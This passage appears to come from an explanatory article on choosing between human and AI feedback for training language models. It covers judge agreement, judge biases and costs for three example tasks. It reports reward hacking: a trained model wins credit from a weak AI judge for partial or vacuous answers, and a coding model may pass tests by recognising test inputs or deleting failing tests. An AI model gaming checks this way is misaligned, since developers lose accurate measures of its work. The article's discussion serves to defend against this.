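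These figures may not apply to harder comparisons. The answers came from models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner, and the models that judged them are now old. Mahmoud and colleagues compared newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with human graders on individual criteria in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, which is within the range for agreement between people.

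An AI judge that does well on ordinary answers can do badly on answers from a model trained to score well with it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a model with each as judge and examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these new passes that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%.

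Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met half of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high scores even when the required information is absent, and calls this "vacuous credit".

Two AI judges can also disagree almost completely about a trained model. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90%. If a developer had used only one of these judges, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose. Human evaluators would be needed to settle the disagreement.

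Lambert suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have little noise but more bias. The high agreement between models fits this description of AI ratings, but the rule understates human bias, since raters can also systematically prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them. AI judges share some of these preferences, though it is often unclear whether they learned them from raters. AI judges also have biases of their own, including a preference for answers they wrote themselves.

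At $0.01 each, $10,000 buys a million AI judgements, but if they all favour long answers, the reward model will reliably learn to favour them too. Developers should therefore have people judge some of the same pairs, and avoid using the training judge or a closely related model for the final evaluation. In the medical experiment, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

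### What current models use

Developers now combine these methods. Lambert reports that models write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, because they do it better than most people except on the hardest reasoning problems. The choice is less clear for comparisons, because academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Developers rely heavily on AI judges for evaluation, though people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

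NVIDIA is one of the more open companies about its mix of feedback sources. It used human comparisons from Scale AI and AI feedback for several models, including Nemotron Nano 3. Chalkidis notes that Mistral limited reinforcement learning for its reasoning model, Magistral, to problems with checkable solutions. Anthropic still uses a constitution, but Lambert says its methods have changed substantially since the original constitutional AI paper.

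Companies keep the balance between human and AI feedback secret, and they no longer explain in their recent documents how they collect human feedback, according to Chalkidis's review, which covered GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Cox's report on Project Lily shows that people were still rating ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2026, but not how much their ratings influenced the model. Outsiders can't retrain a leading model with AI labels in place of its human comparisons to measure that influence.

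### Choosing for three tasks

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and expects to score 160,000 answers per task during training. The illustrative costs below exclude computing for the training itself and assume $150 an hour for specialists, $5 per judgement by an ordinary rater and $0.01 per AI judgement.

| Task | Main feedback | What people do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
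| Fix a bug | Automatic tests | An engineer spends 30 minutes per bug writing tests | $75,000 |
| Explain a medical symptom | Rubric | A doctor spends 15 minutes per question on a reference answer; doctors later compare 300 pairs, at 10 minutes each | $46,600 |
| Reply to a grieving user | Human comparisons | Five raters judge each of 1,000 pairs | $25,000 |

**The coding fix** suits automatic tests because running the program can show whether it works. The tests take work to write, but they can then score every later attempt with little extra effort. The main risk is that the model passes them without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs or by deleting a failing test. The developer should keep the tests where the model can't change them, hold some back for the final evaluation, and have an engineer read a sample of the fixes that pass. A short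 rubric could cover readability, but only for fixes that pass the tests, so that tidy code can't make up for a bug.

A medical explanation has no single correct wording, but doctors can often agree on what it must contain. A model can turn their reference answers into criteria, and the doctors can mark the essential ones. To test the rubric, the developer should delete the most important advice from some good answers and score them again. If the reward barely falls, the rubric needs rewriting before training starts. Doctors should make the final comparison without seeing the rubric, since an answer can meet most of its criteria and still make the urgent advice hard to find.

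The quality of **the reply to a grieving user** depends mostly on how it makes the reader feel. A rubric could easily reward a reply that offers condolences, lists helplines and explains the stages of grief all at once. An AI judge could make the same 5,000 judgements for $50, but it might favour the same tone for every user, such as the secular tone that Zhang and colleagues found in most models.

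Human ratings also have risks here, because a majority can outvote people who want a religious reply, and raters who only imagine a loss may judge differently from bereaved people. The developer should recruit some bereaved raters, let anyone decline the task, and keep each person's choices separate instead of reducing them to a majority vote. AI feedback is still useful for removing replies with clear faults, such as invented details about the person who died, before raters see them. If bereaved raters consistently choose different replies from everyone else, the developer should probably give their judgements more weight.
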